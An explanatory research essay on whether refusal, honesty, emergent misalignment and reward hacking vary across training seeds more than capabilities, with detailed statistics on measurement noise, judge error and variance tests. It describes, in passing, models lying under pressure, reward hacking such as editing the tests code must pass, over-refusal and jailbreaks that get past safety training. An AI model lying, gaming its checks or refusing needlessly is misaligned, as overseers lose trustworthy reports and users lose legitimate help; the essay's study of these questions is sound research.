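# Whether alignment-relevant dispositions vary across random seeds more than capabilities do

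## Training seeds, capabilities and dispositions

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in a training run. Suppose a developer trains a language model twice on the same text with the same settings, changing only the seed. Both models answer 71 of 100 exam questions correctly. But when asked how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, one refuses and the other gives instructions. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the exam scores, and the data and settings don't explain it because they were the same for both models.

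How often this happens matters because researchers usually test only one model of such a pair. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, observe that studies of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) evaluate a single finished model and attribute its weaknesses to its data and safety training. If a second run would have had other weaknesses, that explanation is partly wrong. Exam scores might also vary with the seed, so the question is whether changing only the seed affects a model's dispositions more than its capabilities.

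### What a seed fixes

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. A pretraining run is one complete training from the initial weights to the last saved version. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not learned to act as an assistant.

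In post-training, developers first train the model to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Many then train it on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred (preference training). Some add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

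In pretraining, the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained small open models of 14 million to 410 million weights under new seeds. Its software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training start from the base model's weights, so the remaining randomness is mostly in the order of the examples. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the post-training seed sets only this order. Instead of adjusting every weight, researchers often freeze the model and train a small add-on called an adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Part of the adapter starts from random numbers, which adds another source of randomness.

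Reinforcement learning adds a source of randomness that the earlier stages lack, because the model learns only from practice answers that it samples itself, called rollouts. If one run finds a trick in its first thousand attempts and another does not, the two train on different answers from then on, even though their tasks are identical. "A different seed" can therefore mean anything from a whole new pretraining run to a reshuffle of the last few thousand examples, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

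All of these are training seeds because they change the weights. A sampling seed affects only how the software draws each token from the probabilities a finished model assigns, so the same model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Researchers use the word "seed" for both. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) has "random seeds" in its subtitle, but these are sampling seeds, which the study varied together with temperature, the setting that controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. Such work measures how consistent one model is, but not whether two trained models agree. To separate sampling variation from training variation, Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers to every prompt from every model and used the share of refusals instead of a single reply.

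Fixing the random seed does not remove all variation between training runs. Training runs on graphics processors, which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Each partial result is rounded, so the total depends slightly on the order in which the processor combines the parts, which can vary between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists other sources of variation, such as software that selects its algorithms by automatic tuning. These differences start out tiny, but training can amplify them. The same paper cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

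Nondeterministic processor operations can cause large differences between training runs. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, held the initial weights and the order of the examples constant for a family of image classifiers. They concluded that the processors contributed more of the variation between runs than either of these factors. Users can force deterministic operations, but according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), this works only within one processor architecture. Chang and colleagues pretrained a model again from the same seed, and the new model diverged from the original. Strictly speaking, a seed study therefore compares training runs, and changing the seed is one way to produce a different run.

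### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it is trying to do the task, scored against a correct answer. A disposition is what a model tends to do, out of the things it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls dispositions "propensities". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice has providers examine propensities as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

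There is a mathematical version. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. It gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and *a* sets how steep it is. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

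$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with *A* a scaling factor. Success is now likely only if θ lies between a lower limit *b_l* and an upper limit *b_u*. Their example is risk aversion. Offered $10 for certain, $30 with probability one half or $500 with probability one in a hundred, a reckless chooser takes the last and a timid one the first, and both miss the option with the best average return, which is $15. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula turns into the first.

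The band suits refusal well, since a model can refuse too little (it helps a burglar) or too much (it turns away someone locked out of their own house). It suits honesty less well, because it is hard to say what too much honesty would be on a factual question. Yet honesty is still a disposition, since lying is not a failure of skill. The definition must therefore be based on the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do, and the shape of the curve is at best a common sign of a disposition.

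Philosophers use the words differently. For them a disposition is a property like fragility or solubility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines the view that abilities are themselves dispositions, so that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it is disposed to do it when it tries. This is close to the definition of capability above. An old difficulty for the view is that some agents would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try. A thoroughly safety-trained model may be like this. Perhaps it could write the burglar's instructions, but no known prompt gets it to start, so it is unclear whether its refusal reflects a disposition or an inability.

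A score is treated here as dispositional to the extent that the model could have done otherwise. On a conditional reading described by Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), an agent could have done otherwise if it had an ability with which, under some condition, it would have succeeded had it tried. Researchers can set up such a condition for a language model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (direct intervention on the model's internal activity) can bring out of the existing weights, from absent ones, which need further training. If a prompt or an intervention gets the same weights to produce the other behaviour, the model could have done otherwise. For example, a safety-trained model that withholds instructions has a disposition to refuse if steering brings them out, even where prompts fail. If everything short of retraining fails, the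 score looks more like a limit on capability, although a failed search doesn't prove that.

Exam scores can also depend on dispositions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). When a model declines a chemistry question because it sounds dangerous, the lost mark reflects a disposition.

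### Refusal, honesty, emergent misalignment and reward hacking

Developers train models to refuse requests largely by example. Chang and colleagues follow a recipe that adds safety data, including some jailbreaks, during supervised fine-tuning. Researchers then measure the refusal rate over many prompts, ideally with many answers to each. Chang and colleagues' test set has 1,240 plainly harmful prompts, 3,212 that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, and 1,774 harmless ones, which can show whether a model refuses too readily.

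A model has to recognise harm to refuse for the right reason. If it answers a blunt request for burglary instructions, it probably recognised the harm. If the request is hidden inside a long role-play, the model may have missed it, in which case the failure is partly one of capability. Researchers can check by asking the same model separately whether the prompt is harmful. If it answers yes but still complies with the prompt, it could have refused. Chang and colleagues leave garbled output out of the rate because a model that repeats a phrase for 500 tokens has neither refused nor helped.

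Honesty depends on knowledge in a similar way. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) distinguishes honesty, stating what one believes, from truthfulness, stating what is true. A model that gives a wrong date may be lying or mistaken, and an ordinary quiz cannot distinguish the two. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate them in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and they score the belief's accuracy separately.

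Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). This shows that a disposition can worsen as a capability improves, but the models came from several families, so it gives no information about variation across seeds. The honesty score also depends partly on capability. By the definition of lying used here, a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and the score is one minus the rate of lies over all examples, so those cases count as honest. Weaker models may therefore score higher partly because they know less.

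Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code, after which it could give misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Later researchers used other narrow material, such as risky financial advice, partly because models fine-tuned on the code also gave incoherent answers.

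That incoherence may reflect a loss of capability. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment may be entangled with it. A less competent model can produce alarming text without any settled tendency to harm. Their evaluation, like the original one, therefore has a second model judge separately whether an answer is aligned and whether it is coherent.

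Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on the reward it is given but fails the task that the reward was meant to measure. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) formalizes this with a true reward *R*, which is often unavailable, and a proxy R̂, which is used in training instead. A hacking model raises R̂ through loopholes but does poorly on *R*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the loopholes into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, as when it favours long answers and the model pads. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment is flawed, as when a programming model can edit the tests its code must pass.

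Of the four, reward hacking depends most plainly on skill, because a model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that more capable agents are better at finding such flaws. A low rate of hacking can therefore reflect either restraint or incompetence, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports apparently safe behaviour that could come from misunderstanding the task. Under the rule, the rate tells us about disposition only for models that could have hacked. Testers can come closer to meeting that condition by pointing out the flaw to every model and seeing which ones exploit it.

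Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address the general problem of separating disposition from capability by writing items easy enough that capability doesn't limit performance. Seed studies have a partial remedy built in, because if two runs are equally skilled, a gap between their refusal or hacking rates is probably dispositional. But the runs must be equal in the relevant skill. Two runs with equal exam scores may still differ in how well they recognize a disguised harmful request, in which case part of the gap in their refusal rates comes from capability.

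### How often, and on which prompts

Suppose two training runs each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. Their average refusal rates are identical, but they may fail on the same ten requests or on ten different ones, in which case they disagree on 20 of the 100. Conversely, one run may comply ten percentage points more often than the other on every prompt, which changes the average rate but not the ranking of prompts by how often the model complies.

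A seed study can measure the first kind of change by comparing average rates. To measure the second, Chang and colleagues record how often a model does not refuse each prompt in a fixed set. They call these rates the model's vulnerability profile, and they correlate the profiles of two models. Van der Wal and colleagues make a similar comparison for capabilities by computing Cohen's kappa in addition to accuracy. Kappa measures how far two models choose the same answers, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

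Which measure matters depends on the user. Someone estimating how many harmful answers a product will give needs the rate, whereas someone keeping a list of dangerous prompts needs to know whether those prompts will still work after the next training run. A comparison of capabilities with dispositions needs the same measure for both. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds but individual answers agreed only moderately, so capabilities also look less stable question by question than they do on average. Comparing a steady exam average with a changing list of successful jailbreaks would therefore make dispositions look more variable than capabilities even if they were not.

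## What it means for one trait to vary more than another

Suppose a developer trains ten models that differ only in seed. Their exam scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 1.5 percentage points, and their refusal rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. The larger number doesn't by itself show that refusal varies more. Part of the 4 points may come from the test rather than the models, a point of refusal may not be comparable to a point of exam score, and ten runs may be too few to tell the two spreads apart.

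### Separating the seed from the measurement

For run *s* and prompt *i*, let $p_{si}$ be the chance that the run gives the answer the test counts: a correct answer on the exam, a refusal on the safety test. This chance is a sum of four parts:

$$p_{si} = \mu + a_s + d_i + g_{si}.$$

Here μ is the average over all runs and prompts, $a_s$ is how far run *s* lies above or below μ on average, and $d_i$ is how easy prompt *i* is across all runs. The remainder, $g_{si}$, includes effects such as a run being unusually weak on one prompt. The seed variance is the variance of $a_s$.

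Nobody observes $a_s$ directly. A tester takes *N* prompts, draws *K* answers to each, has a judge (usually another language model) label them, and averages the labels. If the parts vary independently, the variance of these averages between runs is

$$V_{\text{obs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{NK} + V_{\text{judge}},$$

where $\sigma^2_g$ is the variance of $g_{si}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between single answers from one model to one prompt, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's contribution, which can be negative.

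The difficulties $d_i$ have dropped out because all runs take the same test, so a hard set of prompts lowers every score equally and leaves the differences unchanged. Wang (2025) also notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that noise from the choice of questions does not show up when researchers vary the training seed on a fixed test. The choice of prompts still affects the average, since a refusal rate of 85% on these prompts might be 80% on another set. The term $g_{si}$ does not cancel, because a run can be lucky in which prompts the test contains, and on a short test this luck looks like a real difference between runs.

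The length of a test can therefore determine which trait appears to vary more. Suppose all runs have the same ability and the same tendency to refuse, all prompts are equally hard, and the tester samples one answer to each. On an exam of 5,000 questions with an average score of 70%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/5000}$, or 0.65 points, across runs. On a safety test of 100 prompts with an average of 85%, the standard deviation is 3.6 points. Refusal would appear to vary more than five times as much as capability, even though the seed had no effect on either.

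Answer noise is the easiest part to remove. If a model refuses a prompt at an observed rate $\hat p$ over *K* answers, the noise variance in that rate is about $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$. The tester averages this over the prompts, divides by *N* and subtracts the result. The tester can also estimate the noise by testing one finished model several times. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) did this on competition mathematics. Although each score averaged 32 answers per problem, the standard deviation across three sampling seeds was between 0.2 and 1.2 points, depending on the model and the problem set. Three training runs of the paper's method had a spread of 0.3, so sampling could account for much or all of that spread.

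Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives an estimator that removes the answer noise and the luck of the prompts together:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(V_{\text{obs}} - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i V_i\right),$$

where $V_i$ is the variance between runs on prompt *i* alone. The sum is what $V_{\text{obs}}$ would be if runs differed on each prompt independently. Anything above that means that some runs are better than others across the board.

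Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy on the test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on new images of the same kind was only 0.033 points. In a simpler check that supported this estimate, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

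The correction can also widen the gap between two standard deviations. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The raw standard deviations were 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, a ratio of 2.8. After the correction they were 0.21 and 2.08, a ratio of about 10. Both scores measure capability, but the correction could also widen the gap between an exam and a refusal test, whichever of them varied more.

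Someone who wants to know how a model will treat new harmful requests should subtract the variation between runs that comes from which prompts were chosen for the test. If the concern is a fixed list of dangerous requests, that variation should stay in, because a run that fails on those requests is worse for that purpose.

Scores move up and down between saved versions of a model late in training, which adds some noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few saved versions before computing the standard deviation across seeds. Studies that test only the final version include this noise in their measure of variation across seeds.

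### Errors by the judge

Judge error can shrink the spread between runs as well as add to it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, relates the rate *p* that a judge reports to the true rate θ. For refusals, let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge recognises a refusal and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a non-refusal. Then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1.$$

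A judge that is right about 95% of refusals and 85% of other answers has a *J* of 0.8. If it is equally accurate on every run, it shrinks a true spread of 4 points to an observed 3.2. Grading an exam with an answer key adds almost no such error, so an uncorrected comparison would understate how much refusal varies relative to exam scores.

To undo the error, testers have people label a sample of the answers, estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ (and so *J*) from those labels and solve for θ, with hats marking estimates:

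$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat J}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator. For the judge above, it corrects an observed refusal rate of 85% to 87.5% and the observed spread of 3.2 points back to 4.

The correction fails if the judge is more accurate on some runs than on others. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with one judge, whose *J* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both with the same set of labels can then rank the worse model first, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. The two models came from different companies, and runs that differ only in seed are probably more alike. Still, one run might produce a model that often half-refuses, and the judge might score those answers inaccurately. Detecting this would require labels from each run.

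Judges also differ in leniency. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, to such differences at its default settings. If one judge labels every run, its leniency shifts all the scores alike and mostly cancels when the runs are compared. It doesn't cancel when a reader compares refusal rates from studies that used different judges. Drawing more answers doesn't fix this. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces the noise from prompts and repeated draws but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method.

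Finally, a judge may label the same text differently on different occasions. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a medical imaging study, a language model phrases a system's findings and a judge scores them. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds. When the researchers froze one trained system and repeated only the phrasing and judging 20 times, the standard deviation was 0.09. Variances add, so subtracting the second variance from the first estimates the seeds' contribution, and here the result (0.08² − 0.09²) is negative. The seeds may have differed, but this measurement could not detect it.

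### Refusals that change without retraining

*The Instability of Safety* measured how much refusals vary when the model stays the same. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The study counted a flip when the answers to a prompt at the same temperature did not all get the same label. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

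The study varies decoding, not training, so the flips contain no seed variance. There is no capability score to compare them with either.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the five answers should be identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. The differences between texts probably came from rounding in the processors. Some flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical texts more often for Qwen (9 of the 154 prompts with five identical texts) than for Llama (1 of 643).

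The number of flips also rises with the number of answers drawn, because one differing label is enough for a flip. Across all 20 answers and four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts flipped. Instability also varies with the type of request. The study calls a prompt unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label, and 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

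A seed study has to account for how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time. A researcher who draws one answer from each of two retrained models will find some disagreements even if the models are identical. Chang and colleagues allow for this when they compare vulnerability profiles. They divide the correlation between two models' profiles by an estimate of how well each model's profile correlates with itself.

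Averaging over many answers per question makes much smaller differences between two models detectable, especially if both models face the same questions. Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no problem-by-problem comparison, two models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With many answers per problem and a problem-by-problem comparison, 2 to 4 points are enough.

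### Percentage points, log-odds and the effect of training

After the noise is removed, the two spreads still need a common scale. In an invented example, training raises average capability from 40% to 70%, with a final spread of 1.5 points across seeds, and average refusal from 5% to 85%, with a final spread of 4 points.

| Scale (invented example) | Capability | Refusal | Refusal ÷ capability |
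|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Log-odds | 0.071 | 0.314 | 4.4 |
| Spread as a share of the change in training | 1.5/30 = 5% | 4/80 = 5% | 1.0 |

Every row of the table uses the same runs, but refusal varies as much as capability, nearly three times as much, or more than four times as much, depending on how variation is measured.

Percentage points are useful for predicting harm. A spread of 4 points means a typical run gives about 40 more or fewer harmful answers per thousand harmful requests than the average run.

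The log-odds of a rate *p* are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and a small change Δ in the rate changes them by about $\Delta/(p(1-p))$. This gives 0.015/0.21 ≈ 0.07 for capability and 0.04/0.1275 ≈ 0.31 for refusal. The scale accounts for a percentage point being harder to gain near 100% than near 50%. It also fits the formula from item response theory, in which a given shift in ability always changes the log-odds of success on an item by the same amount. In the example, a run one standard deviation above the average refusal rate complies with 11% of harmful requests, and a run one standard deviation below it complies with 19%, nearly twice as many. The corresponding error rates on the exam are 28.5% and 31.5%.

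Dividing the spread by the change during training measures how reliably training produces its effect. This measure most closely matches the claim that training fixes competence more tightly than disposition, but the result depends on the starting point. If the exam has four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and the rise measured from there is 45 points instead of 30. Refusal then varies 1.5 times as much as capability. The starting point should be the beginning of the training stage whose seed varies, so researchers who vary only the post-training seed should divide by the change during post-training. But post-training may hardly change exam scores, in which case the divisor is close to zero and the ratio means little.

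One could also divide the spread by the average, as *Comparison of two dependent within subject coefficients of variation* does for measuring devices. This is a poor choice for rates because the result depends on which of two equivalent rates is used. If a model refuses 85% of requests and complies with 15%, a spread of four points is 5% of the refusal rate but 27% of the compliance rate.

The choice of scale can change which trait varies more in real data too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The median length of the model's written reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, which they describe as stable. As a share of its average, length varied slightly more than accuracy (about 7% against 6%). But length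 varied far less relative to how much fine-tuning changed each measure. The original model wrote about 1,010 words, so length's standard deviation of 11 words is about 1% of the change. Accuracy was 77.2% before fine-tuning, so its standard deviation was larger than its average change.

The study is unusual in measuring a capability and a habit, reasoning length, on the same runs. But reasoning length is not a safety disposition, and another habit varied widely. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

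No scale is right for every purpose. A finding that refusal varies more would be fairly secure if it held on all three scales in the table. If it held on only one, anyone reporting it would have to justify using that scale.

### Ceilings, clusters and cut-offs

When every run scores close to 100%, the scores cannot differ much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the model reasoned in Greek at a rate of 1.00 under all three seeds, and they warn that variance at a ceiling is low partly by definition. Runs that all refuse 99% or more of blunt requests may still have quite different tendencies, which harder prompts would reveal. The same problem arises near 0%, as when misaligned answers almost never occur.

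Log-odds only partly correct for this, because they are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. *Evidence of batch effects masking treatment effect in GAW20 methylation data*, a genetics study that used this transformation, left out 668 measurement sites for that reason. A seed study that drops scores of 0% or 100% loses its most consistent runs or prompts. It is better to choose prompts on which the average run scores well away from both extremes, for capabilities and dispositions alike.

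A standard deviation also misleads when runs fall into separate groups, because few runs are then close to the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random numbers, using 80 seeds. They then trained every copy on a mix of web text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near 0% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, because they failed to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing.

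Small studies are likely to misjudge the spread of a trait when runs fall into separate groups. If one run in five lands in the bad group, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the researcher will report a small standard deviation. If one of the five lands there, the reported spread will be large. Describing the groups separately is more informative. For an addition task, Zhao and colleagues give the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs. Other traits have a single peak. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that the accuracies of an image classifier trained with 500 seeds were concentrated around one value.

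Some apparent groups come from the scoring method. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a slight improvement per digit can look like a jump from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with loss, a continuous measure of how little probability the model assigns to the right answer. The two groups remained, and a test for more than one peak in the distribution gave a p-value below 0.001.

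Pass/fail cut-offs have a similar effect on single prompts. Suppose a tester calls a prompt dangerous for a model that complies more than half the time. Two runs that comply 49% and 51% of the time then get different labels, while runs at 51% and 99% get the same one. In *The Instability of Safety*, the share of unstable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.2% to 17.6% when the share of answers that had to match for a prompt to count as stable rose from 70% to 90%. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the overall flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%. If researchers apply a cut-off to refusals but use a continuous score for capability, some of the extra disagreement between runs on refusals will come from the cut-off.

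### How many runs are enough

The standard way to compare the variances of two independent groups is an F-test, which divides the larger variance by the smaller. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the ratio must exceed about 9.6 with five runs in each group, 4.0 with ten and 2.5 with twenty. The corresponding ratios of standard deviations are about 3.1, 2.0 and 1.6.

In the invented example, the ratio of standard deviations in percentage points is about 2.7, so the variance ratio is about 7.1. That is not significant with five runs per group, but it is with ten. In log-odds the variance ratio is about 19, which is significant even with five. If one true standard deviation is twice the other, the difference will be significant only about half the time with ten runs per group.

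A single standard deviation estimated from a few runs is just as uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With five runs, the interval still extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. An effect that is significant on one seed but not on another does not necessarily mean the seeds differ, since both results may be noisy estimates of the same effect.

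These calculations assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and the F-test is very sensitive to departures from it. Levene's test, which compares how far scores typically lie from the centre of their group, is more robust, but five runs are still too few to be informative.

The F-test also assumes that the two groups are independent. In a good seed study they are not, because the same runs take both the exam and the refusal test. A run that went badly may be worse at both. Yee (1987), in *Comparative precision of laboratory methods*, explains that the F-test is then inappropriate and can miss a real difference. The alternative is the Pitman-Morgan test. For each run, one adds the two scores and also subtracts one from the other. The covariance between the sums and the differences equals the difference between the two variances:

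$$\operatorname{Cov}(X+Y,\; X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) - \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

If the variances are equal, sums and differences are uncorrelated, so a test for correlation is also a test for unequal variances. With *n* runs, variance ratio *F* and correlation *r* between the two scores, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(F-1)\sqrt{n-2}}{2\sqrt{F(1-r^2)}},$$

which one compares with a t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. Yee's example has 21 blood samples whose sodium content a laboratory measured by two methods. The variance ratio was only 1.27, nowhere near significant by the F-test. But the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.98, and the paired test gave *t* = 2.99, which is significant at the 1% level.

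How much pairing helps depends on that correlation. In the invented example, measured in percentage points with five runs, *t* is 3.3 if capability and refusal have a correlation of 0.8 across seeds, just above the threshold of 3.2. If they are uncorrelated, *t* is 2.0, and the variance ratio would have to be about 15 to reach the threshold, compared with the 9.6 needed without pairing. Researchers can't count on a strong correlation before they have trained the models.

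The paired test also assumes normally distributed scores, which rates near 0% or 100% are not. The genetics study mentioned above converted its measurements to log-odds before applying the test, and checked the result with a rank-based version. Both the F-test and the paired test compare observed variances, which include measurement noise. If the exam has 5,000 questions and the refusal test has 100, either method may find a significant difference only because the refusal test is shorter and therefore noisier. Researchers can prevent this by using enough prompts and answers to make the noise small in both measurements, or by resampling the runs and repeating the whole calculation, including the noise subtraction, each time.

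## The argument that training fixes competence but not disposition

The case for expecting dispositions to vary more than capabilities has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competence improves a model's score on almost every training example.
2. Several dispositions fit the training data equally well.
3. The seed affects which of those dispositions a run learns.
4. So dispositions vary more between seeds than capabilities do.

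The argument works only if training constrains skills more than dispositions. Different sets of skills, like different dispositions, might fit the training data equally well, and then capabilities would vary between seeds too.

### Competence helps on almost every example

Suppose a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model learns little about the weather, but it does learn Spanish and many facts. Similarly, a model that cheats on a programming test by exploiting a bug in the grader still gets practice at finding bugs. General skill lowers almost any loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so developers can get a lot wrong and still end up with a capable model, whatever the seed.

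Far fewer training examples bear on honesty or refusal than on general skill, and those that do may reward something slightly different from what the developer intended. If human raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a flattering model scores better than an honest one. The rest of the data won't correct this, because honesty, unlike general skill, does not help a model predict text or solve equations.

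This contrast is weaker in post-training, where developers reward dispositions directly. In the safety data that Chang and colleagues used, refusing lowers the loss on every harmful example. The contrast is also weaker for narrow skills. Good grammar lowers the loss on almost any text, but few documents involve converting dates between calendars, so one run may learn that skill and another may not. The premise therefore explains at most why general competence should be similar across seeds.

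### Several dispositions can fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The same problem arises in algebra when there are more unknowns than equations. For example, *x* + *y* = 10 has infinitely many solutions.

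More formally, let *P* be the distribution of the training data and ℓ the loss on one example. The risk of a model *f* is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The training process is underspecified if many models come close to the lowest achievable expected loss. Developers who choose and check models by this loss alone cannot tell these models apart, even if they behave very differently on inputs from a different distribution.

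Refusal training could easily be underspecified. Suppose every harmful request in the safety data contains a word like "bomb" or "burgle", and no harmless request does. A model that refuses when it detects harm and a model that refuses when it detects one of those words will both score perfectly. Telling them apart requires a different kind of test, such as a burglary request without any of those words. D'Amour and colleagues call these stress tests. Some compare subgroups of the data, some use data from a different source, and some change one feature of an input to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Jailbreaks resemble the last kind, because the harmful request stays the same and only the wording around it changes.

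D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from structural failures, which they would expect identically trained models to share. As an example of a structural failure, they cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so the best-scoring model would use it. When a failure comes from underspecification, the data favour neither the right rule nor the wrong one, and stress-test results differ between runs. D'Amour and colleagues tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all of them.

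Training may favour some dispositions over others, however. When raters reward flattery, the data favour the wrong disposition, which is a structural failure. Even when two dispositions fit the data equally well, one may be easier to learn, and some researchers have evidence that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In either case, most runs could end up with the same disposition. Developers can also rule out alternative dispositions by adding data. For example, training on a few hundred harmful requests without telltale words would penalise a model that relies on those words to recognise harm.

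### The seed affects which solution a run learns

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Given that agreement, the random selection of test examples alone could produce a range of up to about 0.9 points across 100 runs, so the real differences in accuracy were probably very small.

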